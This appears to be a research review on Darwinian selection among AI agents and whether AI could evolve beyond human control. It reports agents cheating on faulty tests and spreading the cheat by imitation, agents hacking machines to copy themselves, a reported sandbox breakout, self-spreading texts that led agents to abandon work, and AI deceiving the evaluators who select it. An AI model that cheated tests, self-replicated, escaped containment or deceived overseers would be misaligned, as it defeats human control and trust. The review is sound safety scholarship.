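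### Whether self-modification erodes safe behaviour

Tests of ability usually don't measure whether an agent refuses harmful requests or avoids risky actions, so selecting agents by their scores may not preserve these habits. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), every model tested became less safe after training on data it had generated itself, and the decline grew as training continued. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that the share of tasks completed unsafely by SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The survey also reports cases where agents became less safe when they changed their memory, tools or procedures. Even experience gathered only on harmless tasks made some agents easier to attack.

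*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) offers two explanations for the decline in safety. One is that safety training can reduce a model's reasoning performance, so selection for performance favours variants that have lost some of that training's effect. This is like the argument that, when parasites are absent, hosts lose defences that hinder reproduction. The other is that safe behaviour depends on a small part of what a model has learned, which further training easily disrupts. In that case, safety could decline without any selection against it. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing models that change by the same amount with and without selection for performance.

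Existing tests were not well suited to tracing such effects. *SEABench* (2026) criticises earlier work for relying on general safety benchmarks and for focusing on retraining and short runs. It introduces tests for agents that keep the same model but revise their own files, memory and skills over long periods, to establish whether those revisions cause the failures.

The decline in test exploitation in AIDE² suggests that some desirable habits need not erode, but the experiment did not measure whether agents refused harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding safety to the selection criteria and giving each agent a part that it cannot modify and that could halt the rest of the agent. Some systems already use a fixed teacher to propose safety improvements. The cross-scenario survey calls it an open question whether agents can stay safe over many rounds of change without human input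 into their goals, feedback, updates or actions.

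## Populations of language-model agents under selection

A population of agents can change even if no agent modifies itself, as long as people or software copy the agents that do well and drop the others. How it changes depends on what the copies inherit, how they come to differ, and who or what decides which agents to keep.

### What a new agent inherits

A language-model agent consists of a model and the text and code around it. Each part can pass to a successor:

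| Inherited part | How it usually varies | Who or what usually selects |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A person or a language model rewrites it | Developers and users who keep the agents that work well |
| Memory files | The agent adds to them as it works | Whoever decides which memories a new agent receives |
| Code and tools | Programmers or the agent itself edit them | Tests, benchmarks and developers |
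| Model weights | Further training, sometimes on another model's output | Companies that build on some models and retire others |

For weights, *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each finished model as an organism that reproduces when a company trains a successor from it. Training within a single run then counts as development, like growth in an animal.

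The easiest way to reproduce a language model is to copy its weights exactly, but Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a line of exact copies can't evolve. Hintze therefore built very small language models that reproduce with errors. In one design, the genome is a short program that trains a new model to write out the program's own text. Any errors the new model makes in the text are mutations.

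A population of 100 such models, each with the same computing budget, began with an ancestor that Hintze had built to copy itself badly. Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies among their offspring rose from 5.5% to 92%. In an earlier run, which chose parents by how little computation their training used, a mutant that had barely trained was selected for 99 of the 100 parent slots. None of its offspring could reproduce, so the population died out in the next generation.

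Traits that were not under selection decayed. One lineage could at first answer questions about all 100 facts in its genome, but after 300 steps it could answer questions about only 84 of them.

Hintze also tried using the weights as the genome, with a program that copied and mutated them. At the highest of four mutation rates, most of the 100 populations died out because harmful mutations accumulated. Another 12 stopped mutating because the same two-character change in each had turned the mutating instruction into a comment, which the computer ignores. Selection also tends to lower mutation rates in living things, but unlike software, they can't copy themselves perfectly, which would stop a lineage from evolving.

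These models were tiny, with at most about a million parameters. When Hintze trained a successor on the output of a 600-million-parameter model, the successor learned to copy the genome almost perfectly. But after about two days on a powerful rented processor, it had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard benchmarks. Evolving a population of capable models this way is too expensive for now.

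### Edits made with foresight

Biologists call mutation blind because a mutation is no more likely to occur when it would be useful. The slips in Hintze's experiments were blind, but edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine involve foresight, because a language model proposes changes meant to help. Artificial-life researchers anticipated something similar. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) quotes an early forecast that artificial organisms would partly control their own reproduction, "giving it a Lamarckian component". Lamarckian inheritance means passing on traits acquired during life.

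Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare these kinds of evolution in a mathematical model. Members of a lineage choose action A with probability f and action B otherwise. In each generation, only one of the actions succeeds, and it is A with probability p. Everyone who chose the other action leaves no offspring. If all members always chose the more promising action, the lineage would die out the first time it failed. In the long run, the lineage grows fastest if f = p. For any other f, the growth it loses per generation, on a logarithmic scale, is

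p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

With p = 0.7 and f = 0.5, the loss is 0.082, so the lineage grows by about 8% less per generation than it could.

Under blind evolution in this model, f never changes within a lineage. The population adapts only as better lineages spread, which can take arbitrarily long if they start rare. If individuals learn and pass on what they learn, each lineage moves towards p by itself. Agents that also generate several variants, evaluate them and keep the best adapt faster still, as long as learning is effective enough. In the most favourable case, each doubling of the number of variants adds roughly the same amount to the rate of adaptation, but on harder problems the benefit levels off.

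The direction of adaptation depends on the evaluation. Suppose the agents' evaluator scores f = 0.9 highest, when the true optimum is 0.7. A lineage that starts at 0.5 improves until it reaches 0.7, but then continues toward 0.9, where it grows by about 14% less per generation than it would at the optimum. It ends up growing more slowly than it did at the start, even though its measured performance has kept rising. Trying more variants only makes it approach 0.9 sooner. Lo and Zhao add that selection on actual offspring can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly.

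Several predictions of evolutionary theory still hold when edits are made with foresight. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection do not depend on why variants differ, so selection still acts on these edits. Traits that are not under selection should still decay, unless the editor happens to check them. Selection on one trait should still change other traits correlated with it.

Other expectations hold less well when a language model writes the variants. A lineage that changes by random mutation usually has to reach a complex improvement through a series of workable steps, whereas a language model can make several coordinated changes in one edit. A steady trend is also weaker evidence of selection, because the model's editing habits could produce it. To separate the two effects, researchers need a comparison population in which the same model makes the edits but there is no selection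 among the variants.

### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues included such a comparison in a simulated market. In each run, 20 agents answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. A typical problem was (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their genomes, which were their system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives with every task).

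Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. An agent went bankrupt and left the population if its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the software picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Sonnet rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The researchers ran three versions of this set-up ten times each:

- In one market, each wrong answer led to a fine of 500 units.
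- In another, agents paid one unit for each token they wrote (a token is a word or part of a word), but errors were free.
- In the neutral control, there was no money. The software removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents.

| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left | Share of largest lineage |
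|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Selection was strong in both markets. When errors led to fines, an agent needed 80% accuracy to break even, so one with 37% accuracy would lose an average of 215 units per round and last about five rounds. When tokens had a price, the break-even point was 100 tokens per answer. An agent that used 160 tokens per answer, the final average, would still go bankrupt after about 17 rounds.

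The agents had no information about the payments, no memory of earlier rounds and no feedback. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the payments either. Its edits were in fluent English, but it couldn't tailor them to what the market rewarded, so neither planning nor strategy can explain the results.

Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though the market put no price on it. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between accuracy and token use. A model that works through a calculation in writing uses more tokens and gets more answers right. The correlation was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and almost as strong in the neutral control (0.78), so it comes from the model, not from selection. Charging for tokens favoured prompts with instructions such as "You are a silent calculator", and both token use and accuracy fell. Fisher's runaway process also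 depends on a correlation between traits.

The neutral control matters most for the market that fined errors. Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in that market and by 29 in the control. The control's rise wasn't statistically significant with only ten runs, but Sonnet may have tended to write more careful prompts, which could explain much of the improvement. Final accuracy was still significantly higher in the market than in the control, while token use was not. The fall to 10% is stronger evidence of selection because it went against the trend in the control.

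Charging for tokens also eliminated most lineages. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. About two agents per round were new in both this market and the control, so turnover can't explain the loss. Earlier experiments would also lead us to expect a single winning lineage when every program faces the same test. The market that fined errors replaced only 0.74 agents per round, so its lineages had fewer chances to disappear.

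The experimenters supplied the copying and the mutation, and they adjusted some settings in a pilot run. They describe the design as "akin to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function". It shows what selection can do once somebody copies profitable agents, but not how agents might begin to copy themselves. Customers who checked the answers would stop paying for wrong ones.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), groups of 12 agents played a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice the amount given. Donors could see how recipients had recently treated others. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before devising their own. Over ten generations, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average, though cooperation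 rose sharply in only three of their five runs. Agents based on GPT-4o became less cooperative, and those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable change.

Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Selection may have favoured generous strategies among the Claude agents, but the trends could also have come partly from how each model writes new strategies. The study had no population without selection to check this. The agents also knew the rules and the goal of the game, so they devised their strategies with foresight.

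### Cheating that spreads by imitation

Behaviour can also spread among agents that never reproduce. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Vaid told the agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified and not to write code to fit the tests. An agent could still pass the faulty test by writing such code, which Vaid counted as cheating.

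Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that then saw one cheated. One of the six commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

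Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests counted as accepted.

Another experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One agent in each network cheated by design. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This gap alone doesn't prove that neighbours caused the cheating, but the team experiments, which changed only what agents saw, support that explanation.

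For cheating to spread by descent, cheaters would have to leave more successors than honest agents do. In these experiments, the agents' weights never changed, and no agent was copied for succeeding or removed for failing. Each agent read what others had done and changed its own behaviour. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the tendency did not pass to the successor.

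Behavior that spreads by imitation could become inherited if developers gave new agents the full records of old ones, or trained new models on accepted work. Vaid calls it an open question whether a cheat that entered a shared memory or training set would have lasting effects.

### Parasites and separate types among agents

The closest thing to a parasite among language-model agents is a text that gets agents to pass it on. Like a parasite, it can't reproduce without a host. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite candidate texts and kept those that spread best. They then released the resulting texts in small teams of coding agents, and in chains of agents that met briefly and kept only their files between meetings.

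Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, generally spread better than harmful ones. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents based on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Infected agents sometimes abandoned their assigned work. A brief warning in an agent's instructions prevented nearly all infections.

Whether a text spreads through a large network depends on its chance of infecting an agent at each meeting. If that chance is 20%, an infected agent has to meet more than five uninfected ones, on average, for the number of infections to grow. In some chains, the original message faded while the text kept spreading just as well. One message promoting American dominance turned into a concern about the Linux systems the agents ran on. Selection depended only on whether agents passed a text on, so its ideology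 could drift, much like the unselected facts in Hintze's lineages.

These parasites arose only after the researchers had built the first versions. The host agents couldn't evolve resistance because they didn't reproduce, and the researchers supplied the warning that protected them. An arms race like those in Tierra or Avida would require someone, or the agents themselves, to copy the agents that resisted infection.

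Agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) live on a grid, need energy to survive, and can take it from their neighbours. An agent can also spend energy to create an offspring, which inherits its personality traits with some mutation. Agents did take energy from one another, but the designers had provided that action, and occasional theft doesn't make a lineage parasitic. The agents also wrote notes and plans that remained after they died and that later agents revised. A language-model analysis of the records identified branching lineages of these texts. This is weak evidence of separate species, because agents can freely combine ideas from different branches.

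Competition can also lead agents to specialise without reproduction. In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026), only the best performer in each round learns from it. Learners with the same strategy compete directly, so the population divides up the available conditions. Here too, being different from the majority is an advantage, but that advantage comes from a rule the designers wrote, and the specialists are individual learners, not lineages.

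### Whether agents can copy themselves to other machines

In tests, language-model agents can now break into a computer and set up a working copy of a model there. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Models from the same two families released in 2025 succeeded in between 0% and 16%. Claude and GPT agents have no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of an openly available model. Qwen3.6-27B, whose weights anyone can download, copied itself in 33% of runs.

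The copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, a chain of three successive copies spread across machines in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. A different Qwen model was less reliable in repeated tests, succeeding in 19% of attempts at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At the two later rates, a copy would need an average of about 11 to 17 attempts to produce one successor. The target machines were deliberately easy to enter and had no other defences. Companies have released stronger models since, so these success rates may already be out of date.

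Official evaluations point to the same trend. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though only in controlled, simplified environments. Reviewers in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they considered conflicted. But they assessed only systems available up to mid-2025, before the strongest results of Air and colleagues.

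Models that can replicate do not necessarily tend to do so. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves, but the researchers had put them under operational pressure and given them access to a group of computers. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that agents in a simulated world reproduced without instructions to do so, and interprets this as a sign of an intrinsic drive. However, the simulation offered reproduction as an option, and agents may choose an available action for many reasons.

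### Which conditions deployed agents meet

Vallinder and Hughes argue that deployed agents already satisfy all of Lewontin's conditions. Agents vary because companies and users give them different models and prompts. Later agents inherit features of earlier ones through new versions of a model or by learning from other agents' messages. Users and developers keep the agents that do their jobs well.

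That is enough for selection to change a population of products, but people still do most of the copying and choosing, so the process is closer to breeding than to uncontrolled evolution. The breeding may not be careful, because many companies and users choose separately and can't check every trait. If they select agents for low running costs, for instance, accuracy could decline on tasks where nobody checks the answers.

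Uncontrolled evolution would require agents to obtain computing resources, copy themselves and leave different numbers of successors without anyone approving the copies. None of these studies found a population doing this outside an experiment. Agents already have some of the means, however. *OpenLife* (2026) notes that they can now routinely use file systems and online services and run code, and that they increasingly have access to payment systems.

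The copies would also have to differ in ways that their successors inherit. In the demonstration by Air and colleagues, each copy passed on the same weights and the same prompt, so the chain spread a single type without evolving. An agent could introduce inherited differences with little computation by rewriting the prompt or memory files it passes on, without retraining the model.

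## The dispute over whether AI could evolve out of human control

Researchers disagree about how close AI is to evolving without human control, and about how safe its evolution is while people still control it. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition would favour selfish AI systems. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich summarised and criticised this argument in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025).

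Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because they differ, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves mainly among relatives or between individuals who can return favours, and Hendrycks doubted that either would hold for AIs far more capable than people. He also expected companies and governments to hand more decisions to whichever agents helped them beat their rivals, and he expected those agents to be deceptive and to seek power.

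### A warning from evolutionary biology

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a related warning in the journal PNAS. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, calls AI "evolvable" if its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. An agent doesn't have to copy itself to take part in evolution. A version of an AI system could succeed because people reuse, fine-tune or copy it when it performs better than others, as The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* explains.

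Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where programs multiply according to how well they survive and spread. They consider breeding less likely to end in catastrophe but doubt that it would stay under control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives one reason for this doubt. Farmers have bred animals and plants for traits that don't affect people's control over their reproduction, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape.

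Another reason is that imperfect control favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a clean-up removes 99% of ordinary copies of a program but only 90% of copies with a trait that helps them evade removal. Each clean-up then multiplies the ratio of evasive to ordinary copies by ten. If one copy in a thousand is evasive at first, about half are evasive after three clean-ups, provided both types regrow equally fast in between.

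AI might also evolve faster than organisms do. Agents can write what they learn into files or weights that successors inherit. Developers can merge whole models or exchange adapters, small sets of additional weights that change a model's behaviour. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to bacteria that acquire a resistance gene from another lineage instead of through a mutation of their own.

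Boudry and Friederich draw a different conclusion from the same fact. They argue that natural selection weakens when lineages share improvements freely, because lines of descent become tangled. In the Z80 experiments, occasional mixing between groups helped programs solve harder tasks, but mixing in half of all pairings made them worse at those tasks. Heavy exchange could also change what evolves. An adapter that spreads through many unrelated agents is itself a replicator, and it could spread because it is easy to reuse, even if it did its hosts little good. Recording which adapters spread and how much each one helps its hosts would show whether this happens.

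The warning does not depend on AI reaching human-level intelligence. The rabies virus changes the behaviour of far more intelligent animals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria had no intentions, but the oxygen they released made much of the planet hostile to earlier life. A self-copying AI system that used resources people need could also do harm just by spreading.

In 1995, Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the idea of a "major transition", a rare event such as the origin of complex cells. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight in nearly four billion years. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see early signs of another transition in AI's new forms of heredity, such as merged models, and in teams of agents that work as units. They say AI has not crossed two thresholds, since it does not maintain itself and deployment policies still limit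 open-ended evolution.

Critics of the 1995 list complained that its entries had no common theme. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), the focus has since moved to the emergence of a new population of evolutionary individuals. To meet that standard, a team of agents would have to reproduce as a team, and new forms of heredity alone would not be enough.

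### The reply that AI is domesticated

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The conditions cover any selection, including breeding, but the prediction of selfishness depends on what happens when nobody chooses which variants reproduce. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too, yet breeders made many of them meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from reproducing. Biologists usually consider a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw.

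Competition need not change this. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become safer because passengers and regulators demand safety. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aviation, since it has many more uses and its developers understand it less well. They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, because an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. They agree with Hendrycks that AI could become a grave danger if it went "feral", meaning it reproduced without human supervision.

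Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that nobody controls AI centrally. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and later users may undo the developer's choices. A company may select for docility, a platform for engagement and a criminal for the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, and that people with different aims are less likely to produce one selfish type.

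Breeders with different aims can still select in the same direction if they share one concern, such as low running costs. In the simulated arithmetic market, charging for tokens made accuracy collapse even though nobody had selected against accuracy. No buyer in a real market would have chosen that outcome, although it is not selfishness.

Boudry condensed these arguments into a commentary for PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in July with *Reply to Boudry*. They invoke the precautionary principle, arguing that if some experts think human society could collapse, policy should address the worst outcome. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that this ignores the harm caused by giving up a technology. He cites opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of fossil fuels and led to deaths from air pollution. But he accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks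 may deserve special caution, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. No experiment can settle how much weight to give the worst case, though most of the other disagreements are about facts.

### Does breeding prevent unwanted traits?

Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can go wrong because developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a million uses has only a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but would occur about 1,000 times in a billion uses. Boudry replies that breeders have always worked this way, choosing dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true, but the results weren't always good, and *The Selfish Machine?* itself mentions potato varieties that became poisonous when a dormant gene was reactivated.

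A potato also can't change its behavior when someone inspects it, unlike the Avida programs that stopped copying themselves during tests. Those programs bear on another of Boudry and Friederich's arguments. They accept that an AI that understood how people select it could pretend to be docile, but argue that it would have to be selfish already, so deception can't explain where selfishness comes from. The Avida programs evolved to get past the test without understanding it or being selfish beforehand.

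Boudry thinks apparent deception in language models comes mostly from imitating human text. He argues that a deployed model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because deception doesn't affect whether it gets copied. He adds that developers retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception reduces fitness. But developers can only select against deception they detect. When they choose among variants, they may copy one because it misled them, whatever caused the behaviour.

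*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a population in which each AI designs its successors and people decide how much computing power it gets to produce them. Fitness can decline in this model, because a successful AI may design poor successors. But it rises to the highest level the population can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of faithful copies. If deceiving human evaluators brings an AI more resources than its real ability would, selection favours both ability and deception.

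A small example shows how quickly deception could spread. Suppose that an AI gets one or two units of computing power depending on its ability, and one more if it is deceptive. If the four possible types start out equally common and copy themselves faithfully, in proportion to their computing power, the deceptive share rises from 50% to about 63% in one generation and 72% in two.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective performance at a well-defined task instead of on human judgment, which would remove the advantage of flattering or misleading a judge. This would not be enough on its own, since the Avida test measured copying speed automatically and programs still evaded it. Harris also shows that catastrophic outcomes remain possible at maximum fitness if there is no limit to how much harm a system can do.

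Better tests can make breeding more effective. In AIDE², for example, agents exploited their test scores less often after a run of selection on hidden data. The experiments therefore support a limited version of the domestication argument, that breeding can remove traits the selectors can measure and want to remove.

Whether selecting for ability makes AI harder to control is still an open question. Boudry points out that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. But playing better chess gives a program no influence over who copies it, so chess is a poor test. Coding agents would be a better test, because their skills include changing software, possibly including the software that evaluates them.

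Researchers could breed several populations of coding agents for ability alone and use hidden tests to check whether each generation stops when told to. In control populations, the same model would make the edits, but researchers would choose the parents at random. If obedience declined more in the selected populations, that would support Müller and colleagues. If it declined equally in both, the editing would be the cause. If it declined in neither, that would favour Boudry.

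### Exploitation by simple programs

Exploitation does not require intelligence. One flipped bit produced Tierra's first parasite, a program of 45 instructions. This supports the claim by Müller and colleagues that harmful behaviour could evolve long before AI matches human abilities. But in tests by Air and colleagues, newer models were much better than older ones at breaking into computers and installing a working copy. When AI could begin to reproduce without permission may therefore depend on how capable it is, even if exploitation after that requires little ability.

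The abstract says that in ecosystem scenarios selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation". For parasitism, this is true of Tierra, where programs could run each other's code, but not of Avida, where programs have separate memories and researchers had to supply the parasites. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* notes that similar kinds of interaction appear in digital and natural ecosystems, and suggests that the possible kinds are the same in both. Systems with built-in parasites can't provide independent evidence for this suggestion.

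How far the results apply to AI agents probably depends on whether the agents can use each other's resources. Agents that share files, tools and computing accounts are more like Tierra's programs, while agents in separate sandboxes are more like Avida's. Researchers could test this in a closed network by letting agents copy themselves with and without access to each other's resources. If lineages that could no longer reproduce alone appeared only when agents had this access, the findings from Tierra would apply to AI agents too.

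AI agents also start with traits that Tierra's ancestor lacked. A reader of Boudry's essay argued that feral AI might stay fairly docile, since feral dogs keep many of the traits that breeders gave them. It might for a while, but traits that nothing maintains tend to decay, as some of the facts stored in Hintze's small language models did. Nobody knows how quickly docility would fade without human selection.

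Boudry expects that an AI that went feral would start a long arms race but not cause a catastrophe, because defenders have contained computer viruses for decades and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Neither comparison is very reassuring. *The Selfish Machine?* lists most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because they have no source of variation, so their record is weak evidence about programs that evolve. Digital parasites have often destroyed their hosts, as in Barricelli's runs and many Stringmol runs. However, those populations were small, and their hosts could not plan a defence as people can. An experiment could measure whether evolving agents in a closed network become harder to remove faster than defenders improve their tools.

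### Has uncontrolled evolution begun?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say the Darwin Gödel Machine is among the systems "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagrees because people chose the coding benchmarks that determine which of the system's agents reproduce. He is right about this, although some variants scored well in ways the designers had not intended.

The July reply relies more on self-replication. Müller and colleagues cite work by Air and colleagues and one experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it would allow uncontrolled evolution to start.

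A reader responding to Boudry's latest essay described an incident in which agents running OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That is a serious failure of containment, but it would count as evolution only if the agents had also left successors that differed from one another, with some spreading more than others. The reader did not mention any such successors.

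Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing five properties to find out whether a system contains a working evolutionary loop. The two best-documented cases each lack at least one of them:

| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine | Chain of copies in the Air demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Creates new instances by itself | Yes, under fixed rules | Yes, after one human instruction |
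| Passes on prompts, code or other traits | Yes | Yes |
| Produces inherited variation | Yes | No |
| Selection acts on the variants | Yes, through benchmarks | No, because all copies were alike |
| Has access to outside systems | No, it runs in a sandbox | Yes |

Someone could combine the two with existing techniques, which supports the view that the danger is not remote. But the checklist alone can't distinguish breeding from uncontrolled evolution, because Rana and Singh count benchmarks and market performance as selection pressures. A company could breed agents with all five properties and still be able to stop them.

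The clearest evidence of uncontrolled evolution would be a lineage that kept spreading after its developers and users had stopped choosing it, and whose inherited traits changed as some variants made more copies of themselves than others did. Finding one would settle the dispute over whether such evolution is imminent in favour of Müller and colleagues, but a failed search would be weaker evidence for Boudry, since a successful lineage might be hard to detect.

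### Danger without selfishness

AI might also be dangerous without having evolved selfish traits. According to the instrumental convergence argument, a capable system might try to stay in operation and acquire resources because both help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's slogan for this is "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry and Friederich mention the argument but leave it outside the scope of their paper.

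In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (2026), Boudry argues that AI will not develop an instinct for self-preservation unless people let it evolve by blind natural selection. *What Does AI Want?* adds that evolved creatures have drives that apply in every situation, while software has narrow goals that depend on context. A language model that nobody prompts does nothing. This is less reassuring for agents that work unattended on long tasks, because being switched off would stop them from finishing. Boudry's claim could be tested by checking whether agents resist interruption more often as their tasks grow longer, without any selection for resistance. If they did, natural selection would not be needed to explain the resistance.

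The objection weakens both sides' conclusions. If instrumental convergence is right, Hendrycks didn't need natural selection to explain why AI might seek power. And even if breeding never produces selfish AI, systems that do what their owners want could still harm people. *Instrumental succession* likewise calls much speculation about AI too anthropomorphic, because engineers, not evolution, have shaped AI. Its subtitle nevertheless mentions a "gradual transfer of agency to AI". People could cause such a transfer by delegating one decision after another to obedient systems.

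### Humans and AI as one reproducing unit

According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's statement *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg think that people and AI might eventually form one "evolutionary individual", just as the first complex cells arose from the merger of two microbes. AI would then neither stay a domesticated tool nor become a rival. The statement calls the idea speculative.

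Rainey's earlier article, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, distinguishes transitions that only change how information is stored and transmitted from those that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. Heavy use of AI could bring about the first kind. The second would require combinations of people and AI to vary, reproduce as combinations and pass on their differences. This might begin if parents handed down personal AI systems to their children, and if families with certain systems had more children who kept those systems.

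At present, people have children without help from AI, and companies copy the same model for millions of users regardless of how many children those users have. The experiments with digital organisms offer little guidance, since the clearest case of two programs that could reproduce only together was one Ray made by hand. To show that humans and AI were becoming one unit, researchers would need evidence that the two were inherited together and that each was losing the ability to reproduce without the other.

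## What keeps an evolving population in check

Uncontrolled evolution requires programs that copy themselves, differ in ways their successors inherit, and obtain enough processor time and memory to continue. People can restrict copying, inherited variation and computing resources, and they can remove programs that cause harm. But an evolving population may adapt to any of these controls.

### Limiting copying

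Whether unauthorised copies can keep spreading depends on m, the average number of successors a copy leaves before someone removes it. Mathematicians model this as a branching process, in which each individual independently leaves a random number of offspring. Francis Galton and Henry Watson studied such processes in the 1870s to explain why family names disappear.

If m is below 1, every line of copies eventually dies out. Above 1, a line may last indefinitely, but it can still die out early if its first few copies happen to leave no successors. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts of independent events, the probability q that a line dies out is the smallest solution of

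q = e^(−m(1 − q)).

With m = 1.1, about 18% of lines survive. With m = 1.5, about 58% do.

Copies can persist even when m is below 1 if new ones keep arriving. Suppose m is 0.8 and 5 new unauthorised copies appear in each generation, perhaps because people release them. The expected number settles at 5/(1 − 0.8) = 25, of which 20 are successors of earlier copies. If arrivals grow by 10% per generation, the total eventually grows at the same rate, even though every line dies out. A rising count therefore doesn't prove that the copies can sustain themselves. Investigators would have to trace each copy to its source to find out.

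In the tests by Air and colleagues, one model succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second step of a chain and 6% at the third. If every copy made ten such attempts before defenders removed it, m would be between 0.6 and 0.9. Removing copies in half the time would halve m. A model that made all ten attempts and succeeded in 20% of them would raise m to 2.

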